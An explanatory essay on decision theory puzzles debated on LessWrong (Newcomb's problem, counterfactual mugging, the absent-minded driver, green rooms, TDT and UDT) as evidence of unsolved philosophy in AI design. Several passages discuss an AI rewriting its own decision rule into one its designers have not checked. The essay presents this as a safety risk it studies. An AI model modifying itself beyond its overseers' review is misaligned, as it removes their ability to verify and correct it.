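# Decision theory puzzles on LessWrong as evidence that AI design hides unsolved philosophy

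## Newcomb's problem and the task of specifying an AI's decisions

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose among its options given its beliefs and preferences. The term also refers to any particular rule for making such choices. Rival decision theories lead to the same choice in most everyday cases.

Between 2009 and 2012, members of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, tried to state such a rule exactly enough for a machine to follow. They began with an old puzzle on which the standard rules disagree. They then found more puzzles, some of them exposed by their own repairs to the rules. Some members, especially the programmer Wei Dai, concluded that AI design depends on many philosophical problems that nobody has noticed yet. Others have drawn quite different lessons from the same history.

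### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version given by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. Its forecasts have been right 99% of the time. The predictor has now left, and nothing the agent does will change what the boxes contain.

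| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick put the problem to many people. Almost all of them thought the answer was obvious, but they split nearly evenly over what it was, he wrote in a passage quoted in the LessWrong guide *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013). The statistician Neal points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that fifty-seven years of argument have not settled the matter.

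### Evidential and causal expected utility

Both camps agree that an agent should maximize expected utility. Utility is a number that expresses how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. Utility need not be proportional to money. The *Decision Theory FAQ* gives the example of a penniless person for whom $1 million has a utility of 1,000 and $3 million a utility of only 1,500. For this person, a sure $1 million has an expected utility of 1,000 and a 50% chance of $3 million has an expected utility of 750, even though the gamble pays more dollars on average. In Newcomb's problem, it is simplest to count each dollar as one unit of utility.

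The probabilities express the agent's beliefs, which she revises by Bayesian updating. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, and that a forecaster predicts rain before 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. Before the agent hears the forecast, her prior probability of rain is 20%. The forecaster predicts rain and it rains on 18% of all days, and predicts rain but it stays dry on 8%. So when the agent hears a forecast of rain, she should raise her probability to 18/26, or about 69%. In effect, she rules out every possibility that the observation contradicts and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one.

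Those who take one box and those who take two accept all of this, but they interpret the phrase "if the agent performs the act" differently.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as one more piece of evidence. It tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news, by expected value conditional on the act. If she learned that she had taken one box, she would be 99% sure that the predictor had foreseen it and supplied the million. The two values are:

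- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT favours taking one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. If the predictor's accuracy is R, taking one box has an expected value of R × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. These are equal when R is 0.5005, so EDT favours one box at any higher accuracy. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 60% accuracy. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged people and that many would still take only one.

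Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Let q be her probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Her choice cannot change q, because causes do not work backwards in time. Taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Under CDT she should therefore take both, which is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

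This is an argument from dominance, which favors one act because it does better than the other in every possible state of the world. Such arguments go wrong when the act influences the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. Causal theorists argue that the choice of boxes has no comparable influence on what the boxes contain.

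One-boxers like to ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. The philosopher James Joyce has a two-boxer named Rachel answer that she wishes she were the kind of person for whom the predictor leaves a million dollars, because she would then have had better options. But she is not that kind of person, and given the options she has, turning down $1,000 would gain her nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) quotes this reply and rejects it. The predictor pays people for what they decide, regardless of their reasoning, and Yudkowsky held that a rational agent should never have to envy someone else's mere decision.

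### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Yudkowsky's interest in the matter was practical. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In February 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, he started LessWrong, using his earlier blog posts as seed material. The institute hoped for what forum members called Friendly AI, a very capable AI that reliably does what is good for people. They expected such a system to be able to rewrite its own program. Any fault in how it made decisions might then shape every later version, at a stage when its makers could no longer step in.

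In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky reported that he had worked out a theory under which an agent takes one box, but had shelved the write-up when it began to turn into a small book. Dai did not expect it to appear soon. In August 2009 he posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. Yudkowsky replied within a week with a summary of his theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Dai's proposal became known on the forum as updateless decision theory (UDT), and Yudkowsky's as timeless decision theory (TDT).

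A commenter under Dai's post explained that building a Friendly AI takes both a machine that is good at finding actions that serve a goal and the right goal, which is in human minds and is too large for any programmer to type in. A machine skilled at inference but without the right goal would be like engineering software given a random building plan. Decision theory concerns the inference, so even a perfect theory would leave open what the machine's goal should be.

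### What a programmer has to specify

Dai asked his readers to imagine being the AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of data, X, that holds all its memories and sensory input. It must return a decision, Y, and the question is how it should choose Y. Telling it to run S doesn't help, because the problem is to work out what S should be. A person facing Newcomb's problem can leave much of the reasoning to common sense, but whoever writes S has to spell it out.

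A person facing Newcomb's problem assumes that she could take one box or two. A deterministic program run on a given input can return only one output, so its programmer must decide in what sense the other outputs are options. The same difficulty arises in EDT, which uses the probability of an outcome conditional on an act. This is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act, so it is undefined when the act has probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore specify that EDT ignores such acts. As a result, an agent already certain that it will take both boxes never evaluates taking one, however much better that would have scored.

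It is also unclear whether the program should choose among single acts or among policies, where a policy specifies what the agent would do for each thing it might observe. Someone who may see clouds or a clear sky, and may carry an umbrella or leave it at home, has two possible acts but four possible policies, such as "umbrella if cloudy, none if clear". Acts and policies coincide in the standard Newcomb's problem, where the agent has only one possible observation, but they differ in some other problems. Another open question is whether the agent may toss a coin to decide. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who does, a restriction that Neal finds unmotivated.

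The program then has to work out what would happen if it took each option. Yudkowsky and Soares present EDT and CDT as procedures that differ in how they do this. EDT conditions on the act, which can mislead. For example, suppose a woman can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Conditional on her having picked up the $1 bill, she probably had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 bill on an ordinary occasion, with no such buyer, she would have been $99 poorer.

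CDT avoids that mistake but requires more information. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the agent needs a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. For Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the agent's predisposition to her act and, through the prediction, to the contents of the opaque box. Further arrows lead from the act and the box to the payoff. To evaluate taking one box, the program sets the act to "one box" and recomputes only what is downstream of the act. No arrow leads from the act to the prediction or to the contents of the opaque box, so both stay the same, and the program calculates a higher payoff for taking both boxes.

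A machine acting in the world has no story to tell it where the causal arrows go, as a human reader of Newcomb's problem does. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky complained that causal decision theory (CDT) takes all its facts about what would have happened as given. He admitted that his own theory had gaps here too, since he could not yet say in general how to draw a causal graph that includes the results of computations.

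Those computations matter because a program, unlike a person, can run in several places at once. Dai suggested treating the universe as a large program that calls S as a subroutine. The AI must find every point at which the universe runs S on the input X, because its choice of output determines what happens at all of them. It must also allow for programs that contain no copy of S but always return the same result. Yudkowsky illustrated the connection with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Mars calculator knows that the Venus one shows the same number, although no signal has passed between them.

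A predictor that forecasts by running the agent's own code is a case of this kind, and it can change the causal theorist's answer. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If a mind consists in the functions it performs, the simulated chooser is conscious too, and the chooser cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Suppose she gives only a 1% chance to being the simulation and cares about the money the original will receive. Taking one box then causes an expected gain of $10,000 at a cost of less than $1,000, so under CDT she should take one box. Where the predictor relies only on statistical patterns among similar people, Neal defends taking both. His argument for one box rests on a contested view of consciousness, but it shows that CDT's answer can depend on how the predictor works, which the usual statement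 of the problem omits.

### Reflective consistency

An AI that can rewrite itself raises a further difficulty, because it can use its decision rule to decide whether to keep that rule. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not want to replace its decision rule after examining it. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky made reflective consistency a test for any proposed decision theory.

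An AI that runs CDT fails the test. Suppose it learns on Monday that a predictor with 99% accuracy will inspect its code on Tuesday and present the two boxes on Wednesday. On Monday, changing its code can still affect the prediction. Under CDT, becoming a one-boxer is therefore worth $990,000 and remaining a two-boxer is worth $11,000, so the AI rewrites itself. If it had first learned about the predictor on Tuesday evening, after the inspection, the same rule would have led it to take both boxes.

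Causal theorists agree that it is sensible to commit in advance when one can. Some, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent may plan one thing and later have reason to do another, so the example does not refute CDT as an account of rational choice. It is still a problem for engineers, because the machine would soon replace the decision rule its designers had studied with one they had not checked. LessWrong's reference page on UDT describes such self-modification as inherently risky and calls the issue critical for building a safe AI.

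A competent programmer in 2009 could have written "maximize expected utility" into an AI without thinking about any of this. The code would still have embodied some position on what an option is, what would have happened otherwise and which copies count. A philosophical question can be called a hidden problem if an AI's design commits it to an answer, right or wrong, without the designers noticing. These problems came to light because a few people tried to spell out a decision rule in full and discussed their attempts on a forum. What can we infer from their discovery about hidden problems that nobody has found yet?

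## Cases that made forum members doubt the standard theories

People who favored taking only one box in Newcomb's problem could reject causal decision theory (CDT) and keep the other standard assumptions, including Bayesian updating and the idea that an agent chooses only for herself, in the situation she is in. In 2009, LessWrong members discussed further cases in which those assumptions also seemed to lead to bad choices. In some of these cases, evidential decision theory (EDT) does no better than CDT.

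### Paying after the coin has landed

Parfit's hitchhiker, a story Yudkowsky retold in July 2009, shows the difficulty in a mild form. A man is dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces will take him to town only if he is going to pay her $100 when they arrive. Once he is in town, paying can only cost him money, so under CDT he should keep the $100. The same is true under EDT, because he already knows he is safe, so learning that he had paid would be no further good news. The driver sees in his face that he will not pay, and she leaves him in the desert.

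Vladimir Nesov, a forum member, had posted a harsher case on 19 March 2009 under the name counterfactual mugging. Dai restated it that August as a short program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An AI has $100. Omega, the forum's stock name for an honest and very accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the AI for the $100. On tails, Omega gives it $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. Averaged over the two sides of the coin, the AI ends up with:

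- Pay on heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refuse on heads: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

Paying is the better policy as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

Now suppose the coin has come up heads and the AI knows it. If it updates in the usual way, its probability of tails drops to zero and the $10,000 disappears from the calculation, leaving $0 for paying and $100 for refusing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the agent should refuse under both CDT and EDT. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the agent has already seen how the coin landed, so its choice can't be evidence about the result.

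Yudkowsky considered a higher-stakes version of counterfactual mugging and thought that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, because an AI that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to pay. But he admitted that he had no general theory that gave this answer. His own timeless decision theory (TDT) did not, since a TDT agent that has seen the coin land knows it can no longer win the money. He wanted the agent to decide as if it did not know how the coin had landed, but he could not say formally what that meant. The puzzle exposed a problem with updating on evidence, which affected TDT as well as causal decision theory (CDT), the theory he had built TDT to replace.

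Many members did not accept that one should pay. Nesov's post drew 299 comments, and a follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), described the reaction as the biggest hornet's nest its writer had seen on the site. The follow-up asked people who would pay where the two probabilities of 0.5 in their calculation came from, which is a fair question because they can already see that the coin shows heads.

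Those who refuse to pay can also point to a real difference from the earlier problems. An agent disposed to take one box, or to pay the driver, is richer or safer for it in the world she actually lives in. In Nesov's case, the benefits go to other possible selves, according to the forum's reference page *Counterfactual Mugging*. Nesov specified that Omega would never make the offer again, and that the coin would land the same way in practically every branch of the quantum multiverse, so no parallel version of the payer would collect the prize. One member said that he did not care about worlds other than his own. The reply was that, before the toss, he would not want his future self to think that way, because the attitude costs him $4,950 on average.

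A commenter raised a different worry by inventing a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With these stakes, refusing becomes the better policy if No-mega accounts for more than about a third of encounters with the two predictors. The case for paying therefore depends on the agent's initial beliefs about which predictors it might meet. Those beliefs matter a great deal if the agent keeps using them to judge its policies.

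### The absent-minded driver

A case from economics also raised doubts, without involving a predictor like Omega. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver whose road home passes two junctions. He gets 0 if he exits at the first, 4 if he exits at the second, and 1 if he drives past both. The junctions look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one, so he can only choose a single probability p of continuing at each junction.

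Before he sets out, the calculation is simple. He gets 4 if he continues once and then exits, and 1 if he continues twice:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing would give him 1, and always exiting would give him 0.

Then he reaches a junction and thinks again. Let α be his probability that this is the first one. If it is, the rest of the drive is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If it is the second, he has already got past the exit that pays nothing, and the rest is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. His expected payoff now appears to be:

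α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

If he follows his plan, then in every three drives he comes to the first junction three times and to the second twice, on average, so α is 3/5. With α fixed there, the formula is highest when p is 1/3, where it gives 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the planned 2/3. This seems to give him a reason to exit more often, although he has learned nothing new, since he always knew he would come to a junction. But exiting more often would leave him worse off, because a driver who continues with probability 1/3 averages 1 per trip, compared with 4/3 under the plan.

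The recalculation clearly contains an error, but people disagree about what it is. One fault is that it treats α as fixed when α depends on p. A driver who continues only a third of the time reaches the second junction less often, so his α should be 3/4. Letting α vary with p still doesn't bring back the original plan, because the formula becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which peaks at about p = 0.53. A commenter on the forum explained that this is still wrong because the formula counts a trip twice when the driver passes through both junctions, even though each trip pays only once. The formula would be right for pricing bets if the driver could place a separate bet at each junction.

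Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, rejected the recalculation on other grounds. They argued that the considerations before the trip and at the junction differ, but that there is "no paradox or inconsistency". In their analysis, the driver controls only his choice at the current junction and must take his behavior at the other one as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. If he is at the first, continuing is worth 2 and exiting is worth 0. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. When α, the probability that he is at the first junction, is 3/5, both options have an expected value of 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

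Dai discussed their paper in September 2009 in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. He wondered why they had gone to such trouble when the driver could just remember the plan, or work it out again, and follow it. Their method also fails if the driver cannot randomize. His best plan is then to continue every time, for a payoff of 1, but under their method he should do the opposite of whatever he expects to do at the other junction. If he expects to continue there, he is equally likely to be at either junction, and exiting has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 1 for continuing. If he expects to exit there, he must be at the first junction and should continue.

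Aumann had won a Nobel Prize for his work on game theory, and Dai did not think Aumann and his colleagues were foolish. He guessed that the simple answer had seemed too obvious to publish, or too alien for people to follow. That answer also ignores the probability of being at the first junction, which intuitively should matter. Perhaps most important, the economists were not thinking about an AI that could adopt any decision rule, and they were addressing one inconsistency rather than many together.

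Dai's own proposal, updateless decision theory (UDT), is to do what is best as judged from the prior. It gives 2/3 without using α, but in the comments Dai called this unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. Some members answered that α has no proper value, since on a trip through both junctions the driver is at each of them. Others thought that α has a value, but that the driver can work it out only after deciding what to do.

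The absent-minded driver problem is weaker evidence against updating than counterfactual mugging is. Aumann and colleagues had the driver assign a probability to being at the first junction and still found that he should follow his original plan, at least if he can randomize. The case does show how easily a competent person can write a plausible formula for an agent's expected payoff that leads to bad behavior. Three such formulas, all using the same payoffs and probabilities, led to three different conclusions.

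### Two copies of one program

The driver comes to his two junctions one after the other, but two copies of a program can run at the same time and may have to deal with each other. The forum's guide *Decision Theories* (2012) discusses this as a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two agents each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs are in units of utility, with the first agent's payoff listed first:

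| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| First agent defects | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

In one prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents gets 20 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Under causal decision theory (CDT), both should therefore defect, even if they are copies of the same program with different goals, and even if each could prove that they will choose alike. They then get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had cooperated.

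EDT handles the case better. An EDT agent who is certain that its copy will make the same choice expects 50 from cooperating and 30 from defecting, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever it thinks the copy is more than 75% likely to make the same choice. Philosophers had pointed out long before that a prisoner's dilemma between two similar people is two Newcomb problems side by side. Forum members gave the case more weight because anyone can run the same program twice. They concluded from it that CDT wrongly assumes an agent's choice is independent of everyone else's simultaneous choices.

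In a related discussion, one commenter objected that an agent would do even better by defecting while its near-copies cooperated. Others replied that this is impossible if the copies choose alike. A causal theorist can accept that reply and still defend defection. Each copy may wish that both were cooperators, but its own cooperation would not cause the other to cooperate.

The forum's diagnosis also requires a program that will defect to suppose that it cooperates, even though that supposition is mathematically false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), complained that Yudkowsky and Soares, who reason this way, do not explain how to compute the probability of an outcome under such a supposition. He saw no reason why the agent should not suppose instead that it is the kind of agent that cooperates, which could easily have been true because such agents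 are possible.

Yudkowsky thought TDT settled whether true copies should cooperate, but he was much less sure about other agents. An agent that merely predicts its opponent will cooperate does better by defecting. It should cooperate only if the opponent will match its choice. But the opponent reasons the same way, so each agent's conditions for cooperating depend on the other's, in an infinite regress. Copies can avoid the regress because each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky did not know how to stop it for agents with different options and reasoning.

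Dai's own doubt came from a case in which Omega asks two skilled people to write an AI each. The AIs face some problems alone, including Newcomb's, and then play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against each other with their code hidden. Each designer receives their own AI's total score. Dai did not think it irrational for two people to defect in a single round. But if it isn't irrational, each designer should want an AI that defects too, even if that means adding an exception to a decision rule that otherwise cooperates. Dai disliked such exceptions, and when he wrote this he was still confused about what to do instead.

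### Green rooms and red rooms

In September 2009, Yudkowsky posted a puzzle that combines copying an agent with updating on evidence. A computer looks up a digit of pi that nobody present knows and uses it as a coin flip. On heads, it makes 18 copies of an agent in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, the numbers are reversed. An agent who wakes in a green room and updates on the color will put the probability of heads at 90%.

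The experimenter now asks every copy in a green room the same question. If they all say yes, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. The agent cares equally about all of its copies and values each dollar the same. On heads, then, a yes is worth 18 − 6 = $12 in total, and on tails it is worth 2 − 54 = −$52. The value of saying yes depends on when the agent works it out:

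- Before the experiment: 0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × (−$52) = −$20
- On waking in a green room: 0.9 × $12 + 0.1 × (−$52) = +$5.60

Before the experiment, the agent wants all its copies to say no, but after waking in a green room, it wants them all to say yes. EDT doesn't help, because a copy that updates and takes its own yes as proof that the others will say yes will still say it. A CDT agent has to guess how the others will answer, and if it expects them to say yes, it should too.

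Yudkowsky first concluded that an AI would rewrite itself to stop updating on anthropic evidence, meaning evidence about which of several possible observers it is. He found the argument compelling but disliked its implications. Some physical theories imply that chance fluctuations produce huge numbers of short-lived minds with false memories, known as Boltzmann brains. A natural reason to think you aren't one is that your experiences are too orderly, but that reasoning seems to require the kind of updating he was proposing to give up.

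Another member then showed that the puzzle did not depend on copies. In this version, 20 ordinary people each draw a marble from a bucket that contains either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse. Everyone who draws green gets the same question as before, with the same payoffs. They should surely think that the bucket is probably mostly green. Yet if all 20 had chosen a strategy together beforehand, they would have agreed to say no. The conflict now seemed to affect updating on ordinary evidence, not just reasoning about duplicated minds.

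That conclusion may be too strong. The questioner puts the offer to 18 people if the bucket is mostly green and to only 2 if it is mostly red, but in either case they make one joint decision. When each of them multiplies the whole group's gain by 90%, the mostly green case gets nine times the weight of the mostly red one, although the group is equally likely to face either. This resembles the double counting of trips in the absent-minded driver. If the questioner instead picks one of the 20 people at random, and lets that person decide for the group if their marble is green, both calculations favor saying yes on green, which is worth $2.80 when judged beforehand and $5.60 after the draw.

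The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should take only its share of the responsibility, which is one eighteenth on heads and one half on tails. With the payoffs above, a copy in a green room then values a yes at 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2, or −$2, and says no. The copy can therefore keep its 90% probability of heads and still make the right decision. Yudkowsky at first disliked the suggestion, though he was not comfortable with his own alternative either.

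Others have questioned whether this type of argument can tell us what to believe. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a later forum post, holds that the main rules for anthropic updating have independent support as rules about evidence, so combining badly with EDT is no reason to give one up. On this view, the fault could just as well lie in how the agent uses its beliefs to make a choice. The green rooms case shows that the standard rules for belief and for choice can conflict, but it doesn't settle which of them should change.

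### The list of 2012

In June 2012 Dai listed the problems behind his theory in *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*. The list includes Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma, and the question of what a decision is and which of its consequences should count. It also includes Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should put the probability of heads at a half or a third. The list also covers logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from known facts, and how to design an AI that cares about the outside world rather than only about its sensor signals.

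Dai had come to see UDT as a step toward solving all of these problems, even though they look like separate subjects. In many of the cases, the standard calculation covers one agent at one place and time, but the agent's way of deciding also has effects elsewhere. In counterfactual mugging it affects Omega's prediction, and for the driver it also determines the choice at the other junction. In the green rooms it determines the answers of every copy, including those that would have existed if the digit of pi had been different. A theory that covers only the agent's choice here and now will tend to miss those effects.

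Dai chose the entries because they had led him to one theory, so they were bound to look related. But he hadn't invented most of them, and they came from philosophy, economics and physics as well as from the forum. His interest also predated any concern with AI. The first item links to something he wrote in 1997, when he was thinking about how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied.

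Some readers thought the list grouped unlike problems together. One objected to the entry on quantum immortality, the idea that if every quantum outcome occurs, a person will always find herself in a branch where she survives. He thought the difficulty was in saying what one values about the different branches, and that once this was clear, CDT and EDT would usually lead to the same choice as UDT. Dai replied that before UDT he had not understood how anything in the physical world could depend on a decision. He had even considered a theory in which deciding selects the branch where one's consciousness continues.

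A second critic rejected the diagnosis. He argued that engineers who wire two robot arms to identical controllers treat the controllers' output as a single variable, and everything works. If this conflicts with philosophers' notion of causality, he said, the notion is wrong and the design of intelligent machines is unaffected. Dai asked whether he would also dismiss Aristotle's first steps toward formal logic, or John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on expected utility. Another member thought that patching CDT the engineers' way might work well enough, but leaned toward a more general theory because a decision rule would have to handle new and unknown challenges.

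## Problems that appeared in the replacement theories

By the end of August 2009, LessWrong members had two general theories to replace the standard ones, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Over the next three years they tested both on small examples, often written as a few lines of code. They kept finding faults, and the repairs usually raised new questions.

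### Timeless decision theory

TDT keeps the causal graph of causal decision theory (CDT) but changes what the agent is choosing. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's one-sentence version has the agent choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it is running. The graph has a node for that output, with arrows to every place where something runs the same computation, including the inside of a predictor. To evaluate an option, the agent sets this node to the option and recomputes everything downstream. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are downstream, so taking one box comes out far ahead. Yudkowsky wrote the rule as a formula in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. The agent picks the action A that makes this sum over all outcomes O as large as possible:

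Σ U(O) × P(O would follow if this computation returned A, given the rest of the universe)

To evaluate an option it won't choose, the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible, as if 123 × 456 had a different product, and work out what would follow. Yudkowsky conceded in a comment on *What program are you* that TDT assumes a "magic module" for this kind of reasoning and that nobody knew how to build one. He argued in its defense that ordinary reasoning needs the same module. For example, someone who types 3 + 3 into a pocket calculator without knowing the answer can learn from the display both what the circuits did and what 3 + 3 is.

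### The updateless algorithm

Dai's theory also relied on an unexplained component, but he said exactly where it would go. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the AI's decision algorithm is a program S that receives an input X and must return an output Y. Its programmer supplies a list of programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, each of which might be the program that our universe is running. The programmer also supplies a utility function, which scores every combination of ways these programs might run. When X arrives, S considers each possible Y in turn. A component that Dai called the mathematical intuition gives a probability to each combination of run histories, on the supposition that S returns Y. S then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, puts this as a formula, in which E is a combination of histories, M is the mathematical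 intuition and the sum runs over every E:

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

This procedure doesn't use Bayesian updating, so the AI never rules out a program because of what it has observed. If a program's run doesn't depend on what S returns for X, the run adds the same amount to the value of every option and doesn't affect the choice. In counterfactual mugging, the run in which the coin lands tails depends on what S would return after heads, so that run still affects the choice, and the AI pays.

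A UDT agent can behave as if it had learned from experience, because behaving that way can be part of the best policy. Dai illustrated this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw the AI states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the color drawn. S looks for the rule for predicting from past draws that has the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. The best rule is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated on each draw would give the same numbers.

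Dai named two open problems in the same post. The first was logical uncertainty. S can read the programs on its list, but it may not have time to work out what they do, so it needs probabilities for mathematical facts it hasn't established. Standard probability theory can't be used to assign them, because it gives every provable statement a probability of one and every refutable statement a probability of zero. In the discussion with Yudkowsky that month, Dai pointed out that nobody knew how to assign a probability to a statement such as P = NP (roughly, that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), or whether doing so even made sense. Yudkowsky said he would be very interested in a formal theory, and that he had only attached a few simple logical inferences to causal graphs. Dai wasn't even sure that maximizing expected utility was the right response to mathematical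 uncertainty, and he called that part of his algorithm a temporary placeholder.

The second open problem was how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. People care about things like their friends and their health, but the code of a universe would have no labels showing which parts of its run amount to a healthy friend. Dai wanted the most general solution possible. His default setting was the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically, under which the AI would need preferences over all of mathematics.

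### Two objections to TDT

In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky recommended TDT partly by arguing that an agent running evidential decision theory (EDT) or CDT would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems if it could. Vladimir Nesov had already turned this kind of argument against TDT in August 2009. A TDT agent picks an act based on its current state of knowledge, whereas a UDT agent in Nesov's sense picks a strategy covering every state of knowledge it might be in. A TDT agent that expected offers like counterfactual mugging would rewrite itself to choose strategies, for the same reason that a CDT agent expecting Newcomb's problem rewrites itself to take one box. So TDT was not reflectively consistent, and Nesov said he didn't want to become a TDT agent.

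He was not much more impressed by updateless theories in general. He said they achieve reflective consistency more or less by definition and leave open how the agent should find the best strategy and what its preferences are. Researchers are still studying when an agent will keep its own decision rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for several versions of UDT.

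The second objection concerned what a TDT agent can influence. The AI researcher Gary Drescher had asked Yudkowsky what it means for computation B to depend on computation A. Yudkowsky replied that B depends on A if supposing different outputs for A lets the agent infer new facts about B. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Drescher showed that this definition is too broad.

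His example is a version of Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor fills the large box if exactly one of two statements is true:

- The agent would take only the large box on seeing the million in it.
- A certain very distant digit of pi is zero.

The agent knows the digit's position but can't calculate its value, so it puts the probability of zero at 10%. An agent disposed to take one box therefore has a 90% chance of finding the million, and an agent disposed to take both has a 10% chance.

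If the agent looks and sees the million, it knows that exactly one of the statements is true. It can infer that the digit isn't zero if it takes one box, and that the digit is zero if it takes both. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on its decision. The million is there either way, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. An agent that reasons this way acts as though it could pick a digit of pi, and it will usually find the large box empty.

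Yudkowsky replied that this part of the theory was unfinished. He favored treating facts learned by looking at a box differently from facts learned by doing mathematics. The graph would then show the full box as a joint effect of the decision and the digit, so changing the decision would change the box but not the digit. Drescher doubted that the two kinds of fact could be separated. When an automatic theorem prover displays a result, the reader learns a mathematical truth by looking at a physical object. Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked somewhat ad hoc, but he thought it also solved a second problem that had not occurred to him before.

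### Two numbered copies

Dai himself found the next fault in UDT. Timelines Wiki dates his post to 18 February 2010, six months after the original proposal. In his example, one copy of an agent receives the number 1 and another receives the number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and they are paid only if they choose differently. Because the copies run the same program and want the same thing, a theory designed with copies in mind ought to handle this case easily.

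Copy 1 considers what would happen if S returned A for the input "1". That depends on what S returns for the input "2". If its mathematical intuition predicts that two copies of a program will choose alike, both A and B look worthless. If it gives the other copy an even chance of choosing either letter, A and B look equally good. Either way, neither copy has a reason to prefer one letter to the other. If both break the tie alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing.

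Dai's repair, which he called UDT1.1, was to choose a whole policy before looking at the input. In McAllister's notation, f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and the agent looks for the f that maximizes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Of the four mappings, the two that assign different letters to the copies win the prize, and the other two win nothing. The agent takes the first winning mapping in alphabetical order, "A if 1, B if 2". Since the calculation doesn't use the input, both copies arrive at the same mapping. Each copy then looks up its own entry, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

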